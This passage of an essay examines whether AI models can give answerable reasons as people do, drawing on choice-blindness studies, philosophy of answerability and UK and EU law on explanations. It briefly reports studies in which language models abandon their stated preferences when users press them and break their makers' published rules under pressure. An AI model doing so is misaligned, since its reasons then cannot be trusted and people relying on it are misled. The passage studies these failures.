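After an unnoticed switch, people usually chose the face they had originally rejected. Seeing more of that face does not seem to explain this. In a second experiment, some people looked at a rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, and still chose their original favourite 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a switch.

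Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found a longer-lasting effect. In two experiments, 372 people in Sweden rated their agreement with political proposals on a tablet, from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to restate their supposed answers, while the others also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. For the ones they accepted, the published estimates imply these average shifts towards the false answer:

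| | Minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Restated the answer | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Restated and explained it | 30.3 points | 20.2 points |

This fits the idea that giving reasons strengthens a commitment, but the comparison leaves out the altered answers that people corrected. People who had to explain themselves corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered answers, so the ones they accepted may have been ones they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no statistically significant difference in either experiment.

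Such shifts do not always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that people came to prefer faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. According to Strandberg and colleagues, however, the effect was gone a week later.

None of these results directly tests Peters's claim about reasons. To support it, someone who says they chose a face for its smile would have to start preferring smiling faces in new pairs. The researchers measured only whether people stuck to a choice or an opinion. Nobody criticised the participants for inconsistency either, although Peters expects much of the pressure to act on stated reasons to come from such criticism.

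Peters also argues that the reasons people give must be fairly reliable, because people seldom accuse each other of acting against them. This is weak evidence, because inconsistency can be hard to see. It took a statistical analysis to show that family history affected the Plymouth doctors' prescribing much less than they said. Peters thinks mindshaping works best where colleagues check each other's decisions, as in medicine and the courts. But a colleague who sees only a few of a doctor's cases could easily miss this kind of inconsistency.

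Peters also discusses judgments that experts cannot explain at all. A doctor may learn a rule in training, apply it carefully for years and end up following it without thinking, having forgotten the reason for it. The judgment is now opaque, but it began with a reason that other doctors had examined, so Peters considers it less worrying than a pattern that a model found by itself. That may be true of much routine diagnosis, though Peters accepts that prejudices can also become automatic. The argument does not cover skills that people learn mainly from examples, such as chick sexing or radiologists' first impressions of a mammogram.

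### Whether language models can commit themselves

Peters was writing about models that need a separate program to explain them. A language model can write both the reasons and the answer, so its reasons can affect what it does next, at least in the same conversation.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write essays praising or criticising Vladimir Putin and then rate him. They told the model to ignore the essay and give its true view, but its ratings moved strongly towards the position it had just argued. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 4.2 standard deviations when the researchers had told the model it could choose freely which essay to write, and 3.2 when they had ordered one. People's attitudes also shift more when they believe they chose what to write. However, the essay was still in the conversation, and language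 models tend to produce text consistent with what came before, which might account for the shift. Lehr and colleagues think this cannot explain why choice mattered, though the two instructions also differed in wording.

A model's response to an answer can also depend on whose answer it is said to be. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when that answer was shown to it as its own. This tendency largely disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

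Written reasons help some models keep to a choice. In the choice-blindness tests in *Aligning to Illusions*, DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice 1.5% of the time when its reasons were still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time when it had stated only the choice. Six of the fifteen models almost always detected the error, with or without their reasons. But when the researchers openly pressed the models to change their minds, the typical model gave up its preference 91.4% of the time. The models were being pressed to agree with someone, whereas the recruiter's colleagues press for consistency. Still, a model's reasons are a poor guide to what it will do later if it drops them as soon as a user objects.

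A commitment that an AI model makes in one conversation normally ends with that conversation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which answer a teenager had written, and collected their explanations of their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. Each session started afresh, so it had no chance to improve. A hospital could save a model's explanations and show them to it later, but the model would then depend on the hospital to remember them.

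Developers can also use training to make a model's account of itself more accurate. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes asking a model how it handles a certain type of request, such as one involving discrimination, and also giving it a request of that type. The model writes its description and its response without seeing the other, and the training encourages the two to match. This is close to the feedback that Peters found missing, except that it comes from a training signal instead of colleagues' complaints.

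Some companies publish the principles they want their models to follow. *SpecEval* (2025) audited models against their own makers' principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's, and Anthropic's models did best overall. *BMMS* (2026) put models under pressure to break the strictest rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide. GPT-4o broke 41.5% of them and the newer GPT-5.5 broke 31.7%, while two of Anthropic's Claude models broke 22.0% and 23.2%. OpenAI's rules therefore described the Claude models' behavior more accurately than that of its own models, though GPT-4o, unlike GPT-5.5, predates this version of the rules.

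Some of the trouble lies in the principles themselves. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on invented cases where two principles conflicted. When the models behaved very differently, the principles were often contradictory or ambiguous. People's principles have the same weakness. A doctor who promises to respect both a patient's wishes and the patient's interests has not said what they will do if the patient refuses a treatment they need.

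Peters's contrast therefore holds for LIME, but only partly for language models. Language models can act on reasons they have written, and developers can train them to describe themselves more accurately. But they mostly lack the recruiter's ability to remember a reason given last week and act differently because a colleague complained.

### Whether it matters that nobody can punish a model

Experts face more formal consequences than a colleague's complaint. A patient can question a radiologist about a missed tumour or sue, and in Britain a tribunal can strike a doctor off the medical register. This is part of what philosophers call *answerability*, which means that others can properly ask you to justify a judgment and that you have to bear its consequences. A model can't be penalised in these ways because it has no money or career to lose.

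Answerability may help explain why people accept advice they do not fully understand. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of clients who follow a solicitor's advice without asking for every factor behind it. The solicitor has to meet professional standards and must be ready to justify the advice if asked.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that sanctions correct motives that machines do not have. A tired doctor may be tempted to rush the last few scans of the day, and the threat of a lawsuit discourages this. Software that reads scans has no such temptation, so threatening it would achieve nothing.

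The reply shows why punishing a model would be pointless, but sanctions also have other purposes. Damages can pay for an injured patient's care, and striking off a dangerous doctor protects future patients whatever the doctor's motives were. A hospital can protect future patients from a faulty model by switching it off, but somebody still has to answer for the error and compensate the injured patient. Sanctions can also motivate the companies that make models, because a firm that expects to pay for missed cancers has a strong reason to test its software properly.

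### Who can answer in the model's place

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a great many people can answer for a harm. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The parents can still ask the driver to explain what happened, and it would be callous of him to reply that the death had nothing to do with him.

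If a self-driving lorry killed a child, the engineers, the testers, the people who designed its warning display and the user might all have played a part. Kiener therefore thinks AI leaves too many people answerable, whereas other philosophers worry that it leaves no one responsible.

Kiener adds that answering for a harm does not require a detailed account of its causes. The lorry driver might be able to say only that he took every precaution and that the accident was beyond his control. Similarly, a hospital that cannot explain the network's score could still answer for a missed tumour by telling the patient how it chose and tested the software, who else read the scan and what it would now change. A radiologist who can say only that the scan looked normal offers the patient little more.

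Many philosophers reject answerability without fault. They think people answer only for what reflects their own judgment, which would excuse the lorry driver and might also excuse a developer whose model made an error nobody could have foreseen. A practical problem is that when so many people are answerable, each can refer the patient to somebody else. A hospital can reduce this risk by naming in advance, for each system, one person who must answer patients' questions about it.

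In 2022, Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning proposed that institutions should also answer to the doctors who use a model. They think a doctor needs an *institutional explanation* of why it makes sense to rely on the system in a particular setting, because neither an accuracy score nor a post hoc explanation of each output is enough. This institutional explanation would cover the assumptions built into the system, how its makers measured accuracy, and how the hospital checks for bias and failures. In the pneumonia case, doctors could have learned from such an explanation that asthma patients in the data had received extra care.

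The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen doubts that anyone can take full responsibility for an opaque model's results in science. Scientists constantly rely on work they cannot check themselves, so they need to trust the people who did it. Koskinen thinks this trust is reasonable only if someone can explain the criteria behind a classification when asked. Otherwise nobody can guarantee that the value judgments involved were acceptable.

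Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* with a form of the parity argument. A scientist who classifies brain scans also cannot guarantee that nothing irrelevant influenced the result, so Koskinen's condition would make scientists untrustworthy too. This is compatible with Peters's earlier claim, which was only that people are sometimes more transparent than models. Peters thinks developers can take responsibility for an opaque model if they have validated it, designed it with scientific experts, monitored its performance and tested its explanations. Some uncertainty would remain, and the level of trust would vary with it.

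This reply answers only part of Koskinen's concern. The developers can defend the balance they chose between missed cancers and false alarms, but not a value judgment that the model learned from its training data without their noticing.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and can violate these duties by using an automated system. For example, a parole board that follows an opaque score may not know whether it reflects a prisoner's recent serious illness. If the illness should have counted, answering questions afterwards does not make up for ignoring it. But a board that relied on a hunch could fail the prisoner in the same way, so this duty need not apply only to decisions made with machines.

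### Whether institutions can check models as they check people

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects that the parity argument leaves out the institutions around human decision makers. Individual judges may be biased and wrong about their own motives, but they have to give reasons in public, and the losing side can appeal. Maclure wants the law to require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify those that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure's objection draws on John Rawls's idea of *public reason*, roughly that those who hold public power should justify its use with reasons that citizens with different beliefs could accept.

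An appeal court checks whether the judge's stated reasons support the sentence. This is useful even if the judge's real motive was different, because the court can find flaws in the argument without knowing the motive. Software that produces only a score gives the court no argument to examine, but a reviewer could examine an argument written by a language model. A hospital can also check a radiologist's reading of a scan by having a second radiologist read it without seeing the first result. This check doesn't require reasons, so it also works for opaque models.

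*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues that, at least for lower-risk systems, government agencies can satisfy public reason by testing medical AI rigorously for safety and accuracy. An agency can then justify allowing a system into hospitals by pointing to the test results, even if no one can explain the system's individual outputs.

It also points out that researchers have found bias in a system that could not be explained. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted how much patients' care would cost, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could measure the bias because they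 had the program's scores and the patients' records, which outsiders often cannot get.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* suggests that people keep an advantage over models here even when they cannot explain themselves. If a manager cannot say why she promoted someone, a colleague may know that the firm has always favoured people who stay late. An explanation from others may be as useful as her own. Outsiders can sometimes explain a model's behaviour this way too, as Caruana's group did by knowing how hospitals treat asthma. But most people know far more about workplaces than about what a network learns from images.

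Institutions can also be opaque. United Nations University's *Rational opacity* notes that bias and complexity have always limited the transparency of human institutions. A patient who complains to a large hospital may never find out who decided what. Maclure's argument is therefore stronger for courts, which usually have to give reasons, than for everyday medicine, where many diagnoses get no review unless something goes wrong.

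### What the law requires of doctors and machines

British law requires doctors to explain a treatment's risks and alternatives, but not how they reached a diagnosis. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, and about reasonable alternatives.

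This duty does not require a radiologist to explain why a shadow looked suspicious. If a patient sues over a wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have to defend it, and a court can reject a defence that has no logical basis even if other doctors support it. A doctor who relied on a model might similarly have to defend relying on it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people additional rights when software makes the decision. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

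Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, criticises this phrase, which also appears in Article 13, as too broad. Telling a rejected applicant that an opaque algorithm made the decision gives them some meaningful information, but it does not help them. Taylor thinks a useful explanation would identify what made a difference to the decision, so that the applicant could judge whether it was fair or improve their chances next time. Because opaque systems may be unable to provide such explanations, Taylor recommends paying more attention to their outcomes.

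The EU's Court of Justice clarified the phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a sensitivity explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result, might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see.

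Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it should not normally apply when a radiologist makes the final diagnosis. But a human signature may not be enough to avoid it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a credit score could be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. A hospital whose doctors approved every output without looking at the scan might face a similar argument.

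Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision seriously affected them and an organisation used certain high-risk systems in making it. This right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers high-risk systems including those for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. It does not normally cover software that reads scans, because that software usually counts as high-risk on a separate ground, as a medical device.

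Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not mention Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it could delay the right in practice.

The cases where these laws require more of machines than of people are mainly outside medicine. When a bank uses software to refuse a loan, the applicant can usually demand an explanation and a human review. The GDPR gives no equivalent right to an applicant whom a manager refuses on a hunch, although discrimination law covers both decisions. Some of this difference is reasonable, because software is easier to test than a manager's hunch. But that does not justify letting the manager give no reason, since a short written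 one would take the bank little effort and give the applicant something to challenge.
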